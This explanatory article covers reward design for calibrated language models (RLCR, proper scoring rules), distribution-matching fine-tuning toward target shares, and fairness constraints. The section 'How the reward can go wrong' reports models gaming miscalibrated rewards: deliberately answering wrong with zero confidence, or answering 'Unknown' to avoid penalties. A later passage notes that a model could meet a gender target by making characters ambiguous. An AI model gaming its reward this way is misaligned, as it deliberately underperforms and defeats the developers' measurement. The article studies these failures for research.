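*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, which is more than the zero for abstaining. To maximize its average score, a model should therefore never abstain, however unsure it is.

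*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, examined ten influential benchmarks to see how common such marking is. Only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. The paper also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong. A leaderboard that counts right answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini made more than three times as many errors.

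A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer loses $L$ marks, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when $p$ is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

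They tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. The overconfidence seen in 2023 therefore persisted in leading models in 2026, at least on obscure facts, although this test measured it by whether the models chose to answer rather than by the probabilities they stated.

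### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put a proper score into reinforcement learning. Their method is RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses how sure it should be and writes down a confidence $q$. The reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty:

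$$R = a - (q-a)^2 .$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

For any answer, the best confidence is therefore $q=p$. The model then earns $p^2$ on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

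Damani and colleagues trained a base model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone, and trained a second large model to judge the confidence of its answers. The results on questions of the same kind as the training questions were as follows.

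| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness behaved much like one that claims near-certainty every time, since its calibration error and average Brier penalty both equalled its error rate of 37%. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

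RLCR's confidence was only moderately more informative. On HotpotQA, a constant forecast of 62% would have had a Brier penalty of about 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21, and RLCR's AUROC was 0.69. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from getting the overall level of confidence right, and a smaller part from identifying which answers were doubtful. On mathematics, the separate confidence model sorted answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with RLCR's 0.67, but it required running two large models. RLCR also reached 0.78 when Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty.

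The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis. When a model gives different answers to the same question across repeated attempts, its confidences in them should total no more than 100%, because only one can be right. The RLCR model's totals on HotpotQA clustered around that figure. RLCR also improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but much error remained.

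### How the reward can go wrong

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If a developer used the Brier penalty alone, a model that was 70% confident and right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.21, while a model that gave deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence would receive none. The second model would also be perfectly calibrated, because its confidence and accuracy would both be 0%.

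Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do learn this strategy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on four sets of questions with many different rewards. Accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets when the reward was either the Brier penalty alone or the logarithmic score alone.

Adding a point for correctness helps only if the penalty isn't too large. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, an honest answer with probability $p$ earns $p(2p-1)$ on average. This is negative for any $p$ below one half, so the model does better to give up on questions it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues saw models do this on some questions in their version of HotpotQA. Accuracy with the doubled penalty was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after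 training for correctness alone. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, but on another mathematics set it hardly changed.

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. They allow the rewards for right and wrong answers to be any smooth functions of the stated confidence that meet three conditions. Stating the true probability of being right must maximize the expected reward. Greater confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one. A better chance of being right must never lower the expected reward. For the Brier penalty, these conditions hold for any weight up to 1, and RLCR uses a weight of exactly 1.

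They also connect these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers. Imagine an examiner who picks a threshold $t$ at random, gives one mark for a right answer and deducts $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. The model answers only if its stated confidence exceeds the threshold. An overstated confidence commits it to answering when the penalty is too high, and an understated one makes it pass up questions worth answering. If the examiner picks low thresholds more often than high ones, with density $2(1-t)$, the model's average mark for a right answer is

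$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 ,$$

and for a wrong one it is $-\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$. These are the RLCR rewards. Other ways of picking the threshold give other proper rewards.

Proper rewards with the same optimum can produce different models, because training rarely reaches the optimum. The Brier penalty is the same for being ten points too confident as for being ten points too cautious. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalize one of these errors less than the other, and the trained models mostly leaned toward the error that was penalized less. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. A reward can also provide the right incentives and still train a model badly. One that met all the conditions led to 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, against 53% for the correctness reward. These experiments used models of at most about 4 billion parameters,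 far smaller than the leading ones.

### Using confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends RLCR by asking the model for two confidences, one in its answer ($q$) and one in its reasoning ($r$). When the answer is right, the reward falls by a multiple of $(q-r)^2$, which discourages high confidence in an answer that came from doubtful reasoning. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls by a multiple of $r^2$. The only outside information is still whether the final answer is right, since nobody labels the reasoning.

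Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems and averaged the results over six sets of mathematics questions, including problems from recent competitions. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error.

| Model | Reward for correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
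| Llama-8B | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |

RL-ARC improved on RLCR in both respects for all three models, though the margin is tiny for Qwen3-8B. RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy by seven points, whereas Damani and colleagues reported that it improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The proof that the Brier term does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, not the one that a particular training run produces. RLCR also left a calibration error of 0.22 on Qwen2.5-7B here, against 0.10 in the original experiments with the same model. Lee and Lee's tests included harder questions, and calibration depends on the set of questions used to measure it.

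With both additional terms present, the reward is no longer proper, because the model can reduce the combined penalty by understating its confidence. If both multiples were 0.5, the model would maximize its expected reward by reporting about 63% confidence in an answer with a 70% chance of being correct. Lowering confidence can still reduce the measured error of a model that starts out overconfident, so some of RL-ARC's advantage may come from generally lower confidence rather than better judgement of its reasoning. The AUROC results are mixed on this point. RL-ARC raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.83 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 on Qwen2.5-7B.

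### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall and wrong about every identifiable kind of question. Suppose it states 70% on 50 law questions and 50 medical questions, and gets 40 of the law questions and 30 of the medical ones right. It is right 70% of the time, as it should be, but a lawyer sees it succeed 80% of the time and a doctor 60%. Multicalibration, or calibration within each of several overlapping groups, rules this out. For every chosen group $G$ and every stated value $v$,

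$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \mid f(x)=v,\; x\in G\,\big] = v ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the forecast for case $x$ and $y$ is the outcome.

The standard way to achieve this is to correct the forecasts repeatedly. The developer looks for a group and a stated value where the forecasts are noticeably off, and moves those forecasts to the observed rate. In the example, the forecasts for law answers go up to 80% and those for medical answers go down to 60%. When groups overlap, correcting one can miscalibrate another. If some of the law questions are in Spanish and the forecasts for Spanish answers are too high, lowering them may leave the law forecasts too low overall, and the developer then has to correct those again.

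The process can't repeat forever, because every correction lowers the average Brier penalty. Suppose the developer ignores mismatches that are smaller than ten percentage points or affect fewer than 1% of cases. Each correction then lowers the penalty by at least $0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0001$. The penalty starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so the process ends after at most 10,000 corrections. The developer needs only one outcome for each case and a record of which groups the case belongs to, but each group must contain enough cases to estimate the rates.

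The same procedure works for some statistics other than probabilities. Noarov and Roth prove that, for continuous statistics and under mild technical conditions, multicalibration is possible exactly when the statistic is elicitable. For an elicitable statistic, a simple check shows whether a forecast is too high or too low on average. For a mean, the check is the forecast minus the outcome. For a 90th percentile, it is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast, minus 0.9. The developer can use this check to decide whether to raise or lower each group's forecasts.

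Noarov and Roth apply the result to measures of financial risk. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. No method can multicalibrate it on its own, but it can be multicalibrated together with the quantile where those worst cases begin, much as variance can be multicalibrated together with the mean.

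## How can a target share of outputs be turned into a reward?

A developer can steer a model to a target share by giving the same bonus to every output with the desired feature and adding a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. The bonus alone would push the share to 100%. With the penalty, training settles on a mixture, and the developer can choose the bonus so that the mixture has the target share. The right bonus depends on how common the feature was before training.

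### The nearest distribution that meets the target

Many models can meet the same target. For example, a model that could produce only two stories, one about a female lawyer and one about a male lawyer, would meet a target of 50% women by picking between them at random. To exclude such solutions, Khalifa and colleagues look for the distribution that meets the target with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, which changes the share while preserving as much as possible of everything else.

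Let $a(x)$ be the base model's probability of giving output $x$. Let $\varphi(x)$ be 1 if $x$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, so that the target share $\mu$ is the required average of $\varphi$. The nearest distribution has the form

$$p(x) = \frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number still to be found and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of the base model. It multiplies the probability of every output with the feature by one factor and that of every output without it by another.

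To prove this, choose $\lambda$ so that $p$ meets the target, and let $c$ be any other distribution that meets it. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,a) = \sum_x c(x)\ln\frac{c(x)}{p(x)} + \sum_x c(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{a(x)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,p) + \lambda\mu - \ln Z .$$

The last step works because $\ln(p/a)$ equals $\lambda\varphi - \ln Z$, and the average of $\varphi$ under $c$ is $\mu$. The terms $\lambda\mu$ and $\ln Z$ are the same for every distribution that meets the target, so only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,p)$ can differ. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if $c$ equals $p$. The tilt $p$ is therefore the unique nearest distribution to $a$ among those that meet the target.

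With several features, the exponent becomes a sum, $\lambda_1\varphi_1(x) + \lambda_2\varphi_2(x) + \dots$, with one $\lambda$ for each target. The base model must sometimes produce each feature, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. If the target is 100%, $\lambda$ grows without limit and the tilt becomes a filter that discards every output without the feature. The formula therefore also covers pointwise properties, as a limiting case.

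### What sets the size of the bonus

If the base model's share is $s$, tilting changes it to $se^{\lambda}/(se^{\lambda}+1-s)$. Setting this equal to $\mu$ gives a formula that Smith and colleagues work out:

$$\lambda = \ln\frac{\mu\,(1-s)}{(1-\mu)\,s} .$$

Khalifa and colleagues' main example is a model that writes short biographies, of which only 7.4% are about women. For a target of one half, $\lambda$ is $\ln(0.926/0.074)$, or about 2.53. Each biography of a woman becomes about 6.8 times as likely as before, and each biography of a man about 0.54 times as likely. The ratio of these factors is about 12.5, which is $e^\lambda$.

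The same bonus has very different effects on other base models.

| Women's share in the base model | Share after a bonus of 2.53 | Bonus needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 16% | 4.18 |
| 7.4% | 50% | 2.53 |
| 18% | 73% | 1.52 |
| 50% | 93% | 0 |

A labeller can determine $\varphi(x)$ by reading one biography, but can't tell from it whether the bonus $\lambda$ should be 2.53 or 1.52, because $\lambda$ depends on the base model's share, which has to be measured. If a developer trains a new base model with a different share and keeps the old bonus, the new model will miss the target. The bonus is also the same for well-written and poorly written biographies of women.

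Developers can use the bonus in ordinary reward training. When training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best policy is proportional to $a(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Setting $r(x)$ to $\lambda\varphi(x)$ and $\beta$ to 1 gives exactly the tilt above. A developer who instead gives one point for each biography of a woman reaches 50% only if $\beta$ is about 0.40. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching, in which a developer chooses a target distribution and trains a model to fit it. In ordinary reward training, the reward and the penalty together determine the target distribution, even if the developer never works out what it is.

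### Estimating the bonus and fitting the model

Khalifa and colleagues split the work into two stages. In the first, they draw 20,000 texts from the base model and weight each by $e^{\lambda\varphi(x)}$. The weighted share of texts with a feature estimates that feature's share under the tilted distribution. This technique is called importance sampling. They then adjust $\lambda$ until the estimated share is close to the target. For a single yes-or-no feature, they can find $\lambda$ by counting the texts that have the feature and applying the formula. With several features, they have to search for all the $\lambda$ values together, because raising the share of artists also changes the shares of scientists and athletes.

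A larger sample brings the final share closer to the target. A hundred biographies from the base model would include about seven of women, and chance variation in that count would typically move the final share by nine or ten percentage points. With 20,000 biographies, the typical error is less than one point.

The second stage is harder because the tilt specifies how much likelier each finished text should become, but a language model writes one word at a time and cannot draw from the tilted distribution directly. Khalifa and colleagues train a policy to imitate that distribution. They draw texts from a sampler, weight each one by its tilted probability $a(x)e^{\lambda\varphi(x)}$ divided by its probability under the sampler, and make each text more probable in the policy in proportion to its weight. The base model is the first sampler, so at the start a biography of a woman counts 12.5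 times as much as one of a man. Whenever the policy gets closer to the tilted distribution than the current sampler, they use the policy as the new sampler.

They tested this in 2020 on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model that had been trained further on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Some experiments combined a target of 50% women with a requirement that every biography be about someone in one chosen profession.

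| Experiment | Feature | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| All in sports, half women | Sports / women | 17.5% / 7.4% | 100% / 50% | 92.9% / 31.9% |
| All in art, half women | Art / women | 11.4% / 7.4% | 100% / 50% | 88.6% / 36.6% |
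| All in business, half women | Business / women | 10.1% / 7.4% | 100% / 50% | 82.4% / 37.7% |
| All in science, half women | Science / women | 1.2% / 7.4% | 100% / 50% | 74.7% / 28.8% |

These figures come from the paper's table, and its text gives slightly different ones, such as 35.6% for women in the first experiment. Every share moved in the right direction, and one training run could raise some shares while lowering others. But none of the large increases reached its target, and the results were worst for science, the rarest profession.

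Part of the shortfall could have come from the first stage. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting $\lambda$ once the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single target of 50% allows an estimated share as low as 40%. But a follow-up by Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, suggests that most of it came from the second stage. They estimated the tilt again for the experiment with scientists, then used Khalifa and colleagues' trained model to write drafts. They kept a draft more often if the tilt gave it a higher probability than the trained model did, and discarded the rest.

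The trained model alone produced 27.3% women and 69.0% scientists. Keeping about one draft in ten raised these figures to 44.8% and 99.7%, and keeping one in a thousand raised them to 49.5% and 99.8%. The tilted distribution was therefore close to the target, but the policy had failed to learn it. Filtering closes the gap, but it requires generating ten or a thousand drafts for every text.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues found that GPT-2 had difficulty learning even a simple property. They drew a million texts from the model, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and used most of these for ordinary supervised training. The version that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its outputs. Further training raised this share but caused overfitting.

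### A penalty for missing the target

Smith and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, have two methods for training a model towards the same kind of target. The first replaces the exact constraint with a penalty. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a base model $\pi_0$, it minimises

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varphi]-\mu\big)^2 + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) .$$

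The developer doesn't have to estimate $\lambda$ in advance. Smith and colleagues show that the ideal solution is again an exponential tilt, with

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\big(\mu - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\varphi]\big) .$$

The implied bonus is proportional to the remaining gap, so it would vanish if the model met the target. The best policy therefore always falls short. For the biographies, with a base share of 7.4% women and a target of 50%, the best policy produces 39.5% women if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 48.8% if $\beta$ is 0.01. A smaller $\beta$ brings the share closer to the target but lets the model move further from where it started. Smith and colleagues try several values and compare the results.

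Estimating the squared gap from a batch of outputs introduces the same bias towards uniformity as scoring small sets of stories. If 64 stories come from a perfectly balanced model, chance alone makes the squared gap about 0.004 on average, as much as a real gap of six points. Smith and colleagues estimate this extra term from the batch and subtract it:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\varphi(x_i)-\mu\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_i\big(\varphi(x_i)-\bar\varphi\big)^2 ,$$

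where $M$ is the number of outputs in the batch and $\bar\varphi$ is their average. This is the same as taking every pair of different outputs, multiplying $\varphi(x_i)-\mu$ by $\varphi(x_j)-\mu$, and averaging the products. It therefore extends the unbiased score for two stories to a whole batch.

In their second method, Smith and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from the base model's outputs, as Khalifa and colleagues do, and then run KL-penalised training with $\lambda\varphi(x)$ as the reward. This training minimises the divergence of the policy from the tilted distribution, which they can estimate directly from the policy's own outputs. Khalifa and colleagues minimise the divergence in the other direction, which is an average over texts from the tilted distribution. The reward method avoids a search over values of $\beta$, and Smith and colleagues recommend trying it first when computing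 power is limited.

### Stories about lawyers and other workers

Gemma-2-9B-IT generated the lawyer stories, only 18% of which were about women. Smith and colleagues first tried to fix this without training, by adding a request to the prompt for male and female characters with roughly equal probabilities. This reduced the imbalance, but much of it remained, so they trained the model with the request still in the prompt.

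They set a target of equal numbers of men and women for each of eight professions, and trained one set of added weights on the sum of the eight losses. Each batch contained 64 stories per profession. Training took 200 steps and about six hours on a single processor.

The penalty method removed up to 94% of the gender imbalance, compared with about 81% for Khalifa and colleagues' method on the same model. The reward method was slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the base model. Most of the improvement therefore came from the penalty, which also moved the model further from the base model.

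That movement was still small. The KL divergences in the two directions added up to less than 1.7 per story, or less than 0.01 for each word or piece of a word. For comparison, moving a share from 18% to 50% and changing nothing else gives a total of about 0.49, though the total would be higher for a more lopsided profession. Smith and colleagues report that the stories did not get worse, but their evidence is a handful of examples. Results were mixed on six professions left out of training.

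### Animals and proteins

Smith and colleagues also trained an image generator of animal faces. When it was asked for wildlife, 36% of its images were lions and fewer than 7% were foxes or wolves. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of six species, and measured the imbalance as the share of images that would have to change species to reach that target. The penalty method reduced this share from 31% to 10%.

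The improvement was uneven. Foxes rose from 3% to 16% and wolves from 4% to 18%, but tigers fell from 13% to 9%, further from the target of about 17%. About 8% of the new images matched none of the six species, including some dogs and cats, and others blended several animals. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real photographs, rose from 15.9 to 21.0 (lower is better). The reward method barely changed the model.

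A set of shares can describe the shape of a whole distribution of proteins. A protein chain folds into coils called helices, flat stretches called strands, and loops that connect them. Two protein-design models, Genie2 and ESM3-open, rarely produced structures with many strands. Smith and colleagues chose 99 pairs of upper limits, one for helices and one for strands. For each pair, they trained the models to match the share of generated structures below both limits to the share of natural proteins below both.

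The penalty method reduced the distance from the natural mix nearly fivefold for Genie2 and twofold for ESM3-open. It also increased the share of implausible designs, meaning structures that software could not closely reproduce by proposing an amino-acid sequence and predicting how it folds. Adding more randomness to the original models produced many more implausible designs, 74% for Genie2 compared with 14% after training.

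### Rare features and long lists of targets

A reward can only reinforce outputs that the model sometimes produces. Smith and colleagues tested this on a simple simulated model with two clusters of outputs, drawing a batch of 100 outputs for each training step. When they tried to halve the share of a cluster that made up 1% of outputs, both methods removed 80–90% of the error. At 0.1%, a typical batch contained no output from the cluster, and the methods removed only about half of the error. Performance got worse for rarer clusters.

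Raising a rare cluster's share worked better. Both methods could take a cluster from 0.1% to 80% of outputs, presumably because each increase gave the next batch more examples. When the cluster was rarer still, the reward method never changed its share, while the penalty method succeeded in some runs and had no effect in others, depending on whether enough examples turned up by chance.

Long lists of targets cause a different problem, and only for the reward method. In another simulation, each output had many independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and the aim was to raise them all to 80%. With more than 30 features, it was usually impossible to estimate the bonuses from 100,000 samples, because reweighting a sample can't produce an average outside the sample's range. With 50 features, the target average is 40 per output, but only about one base output in 100,000 has that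 many. The penalty method removed most of the error with as many as 1,000 features, although it moved the model further than necessary.

The same difficulty arose with the proteins, where Smith and colleagues had to cut the number of targets from 99 to 15 for the reward method. The hundreds of simultaneous constraints mentioned in the paper's summary were in the simulations. The tests on practical models used at most 99.

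### Balancing image diffusion models

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Smith and colleagues describe two methods designed for these models. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen and colleagues (2024) balance classes of images with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change. Their method needs a classifier that outputs probabilities, and it did not fully reach the desired proportions.

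In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi and colleagues (2026) alternate between training the model and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier plays the role of $\lambda$, setting how much weight missing the target carries. The bonus keeps growing while the share is too low, whereas the penalty method's bonus shrinks to zero as the gap closes. In principle, the growing bonus removes the shortfall. Khalafi and colleagues tested the method with up to four constraints.

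Smith and colleagues adapted the approach for their simulations and combined it with their squared penalty. The combination performed about as well as the penalty alone, doing better in one test of rare features and worse in another. They preferred the penalty alone because the multiplier's update frequency is another setting to tune.

### Who chooses the target?

The same calculation works for any attainable target. Women are the subjects of about 18.6% of the biographies on English Wikipedia, according to a 2015 study that Khalifa and colleagues cite. Only 7.4% of the biographies their model generated were about women, so it underrepresented them even compared with the encyclopedia it imitated. Matching Wikipedia's share would take a bonus of about 1.05, and generating equal numbers of biographies about women and men would take 2.53. Both bonuses correct the distortion that the model introduced,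 but the larger one also departs from the source.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the targets themselves. Khalifa and colleagues call their four targets for professions arbitrary. Smith and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of six animals, although lions made up 26% of the wildlife photographs used to train the generator and wolves 9%. The protein targets are easier to justify because the stated aim was to resemble natural proteins, and the targets came from a database of those proteins. For stories and biographies, no measurement can settle whether the output should match a profession, match its source or show equal numbers. Developers have to make that choice openly, because the reward will push the model toward whatever number they enter.

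### When the classifier is wrong

All these methods control the share of outputs that a classifier labels as having the feature, which may differ from the share that really has it. The classifiers in the experiments were crude. Khalifa and colleagues identified biographies of women by the proportion of female pronouns. One text from their trained model describes an "american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and then calls this person "he".

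Small error rates can cause large errors in the final share when the feature is rare. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the biographies of women and wrongly flags 5% of those of men. If 7.4% of a model's biographies are of women, the classifier flags 11.3% of all the biographies, and two in five of those flagged are of men. The tilt makes every flagged biography more likely by the same factor, so it also increases the share of wrongly flagged biographies of men.

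| | Base model | After tilting to 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women, flagged | 6.7% | 29.5% |
| Women, missed | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Men, flagged by mistake | 4.6% | 20.5% |
| Men, not flagged | 88.0% | 49.6% |

The developer would measure 50%, but only 30% of the biographies would be about women. Raising the target doesn't fully solve the problem. For a true share of 50%, the classifier would have to flag 85% of the biographies as being about women, and it would be mistaking about seven in ten of the remaining men for women. It is better to improve the classifier and have people check a sample of flagged outputs before and after training.

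Smith and colleagues' rule for the stories labels a character's gender by checking whether the second sentence starts with a pronoun, and otherwise searching the first sentence for a title or a known first name. It counts a woman as 1, a man as −1 and a character whose gender it can't determine as 0. The target is an average of zero, so a model could meet it by making every character's gender ambiguous.

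The KL penalty discourages that extreme, but the nearest balanced distribution still contains more ambiguous characters than the base model's. Suppose 89% of a profession's characters are men, 1% are women and 10% are undetermined. In the nearest distribution with equal shares of men and women, 35% are undetermined. Smith and colleagues' measure of imbalance would miss this increase because it excludes undetermined characters. The characters in their four published stories from before training are named Ben, Ben, Mary and Ben, and those in the four from after training are named Sam, Sam, Ray and Mia. Four stories are too few to establish a pattern, but the lawyer called Sam illustrates the problem. The first "he" appears in the third sentence, so his label depends on how the name list classifies "Sam". Separate targets for the shares of women and men would prevent the model from balancing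 them by making more characters ambiguous.

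## How is demographic parity trained as a constraint?

To train a classifier for demographic parity, developers minimise its error rate subject to a limit on the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. The training program adds a penalty for the gap and increases the penalty's weight until the gap falls within the limit. At any given weight, the penalty can be split into a small penalty or bonus for each decision, so the program can still learn from one case at a time. But the right weight depends on the whole population, as did the bonus for stories about women.

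For a classifier $h$ that accepts or rejects people from groups A and B, the problem is

$$\min_h \ \mathrm{err}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |r_A(h) - r_B(h)| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the share of people it misjudges, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two acceptance rates, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted gap. This is an example of a rate constraint, a limit on how often a model gives a certain output over a dataset or group. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, write many other goals in the same form, such as a minimum accuracy for every group or a cap on how many decisions change when a new model replaces an old one. Parity is easy to measure by comparison. It ignores whether the decisions were right, so a developer can check it with records of group membership and no record of outcomes.

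A developer could instead add a fixed-weight penalty for the gap. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints because "a gap of at most two points" means the same thing however many other requirements the model has to meet, whereas penalty weights interact and have to be set by trial and error.

### A price on the gap

If group A has the higher acceptance rate, the training objective becomes

$$L(h,\lambda) = \mathrm{err}(h) + \lambda\,\big(r_A(h) - r_B(h) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

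This is the Lagrangian of the problem, and the price $\lambda$ is its Lagrange multiplier. (A second multiplier covers the case where group B has the higher rate.) Researchers describe training as a game between two players. One chooses the model to make $L$ as small as possible, and the other chooses the price to make it as large as possible. When the gap exceeds the limit, the second player gains by raising the price. When the gap is smaller than the limit, that player gains by lowering it, though never below zero. In practice both players are steps in one program, which alternates between improving the model and updating the price:

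$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(r_A - r_B - \varepsilon)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan. Their chances of repaying range evenly from 30% to 80% in group A and from 20% to 70% in group B, and the model estimates these chances correctly. Rejecting someone who would repay and approving someone who would default both count as mistakes. The model makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone with a chance above 50%, which means 60 people from A and 40 from B.

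One mistake adds 1/200 to the error rate, while one more approval in group A adds 1/100 to that group's acceptance rate. Each approval in A therefore counts as $2\lambda$ mistakes, and each approval in B cancels the same number. Approving someone in A who has a chance $p$ of repaying counts as $1-p+2\lambda$ mistakes on average, and rejecting them counts as $p$. The model should approve that person if $p$ is above $0.5+\lambda$. In group B, the threshold is $0.5-\lambda$.

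| Price $\lambda$ | Charge in A and bonus in B, in mistakes | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 60 | 40 | 74 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 55 | 45 | 74.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 55% | 45% | 50 | 50 | 75 |

Suppose the developer permits no gap between groups, and each update adds an eighth of the remaining gap to the penalty weight. The initial gap of 0.20 raises the weight to 0.025, which halves the gap, so the next increase is half as large. The weight approaches 0.05 as the gap approaches zero, and it has to stay there because the gap would reopen without the penalty.

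If the developer permitted a gap of ten points, the weight on the gap would settle at 0.025. Selection rates of 55% and 45% would satisfy the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for employers under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, since 45 is 82% of 55. The weight also measures how much the constraint reduces accuracy. At 0.05, closing the last percentage point of the gap adds about a tenth of a mistake among the 200 applicants.

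The charge and bonus differ when the groups are different sizes. If A had 150 applicants and B had 50, the bonus for each approval in B would be three times the charge for each approval in A, because one approval changes B's approval rate three times as much as it changes A's.

### Turning the price into weighted labels

At a fixed price, the problem is ordinary classification in which some mistakes matter more than others. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use this to train for parity with standard software that has no notion of fairness. At a price of 0.05 in the loan example, past applicants would receive these labels and weights:

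| | Repaid the loan | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Approve, weight 0.9 | Reject, weight 1.1 |
| Group B | Approve, weight 1.1 | Reject, weight 0.9 |

The weight is the difference between the penalties for the two decisions. For a member of A who repaid, the penalty is 0.1 for approval and 1 for rejection, so the weight is 0.9. The labels change only if the penalty for approval exceeds 1, the penalty for a mistake. The training data would then label people in A who had repaid as rejections.

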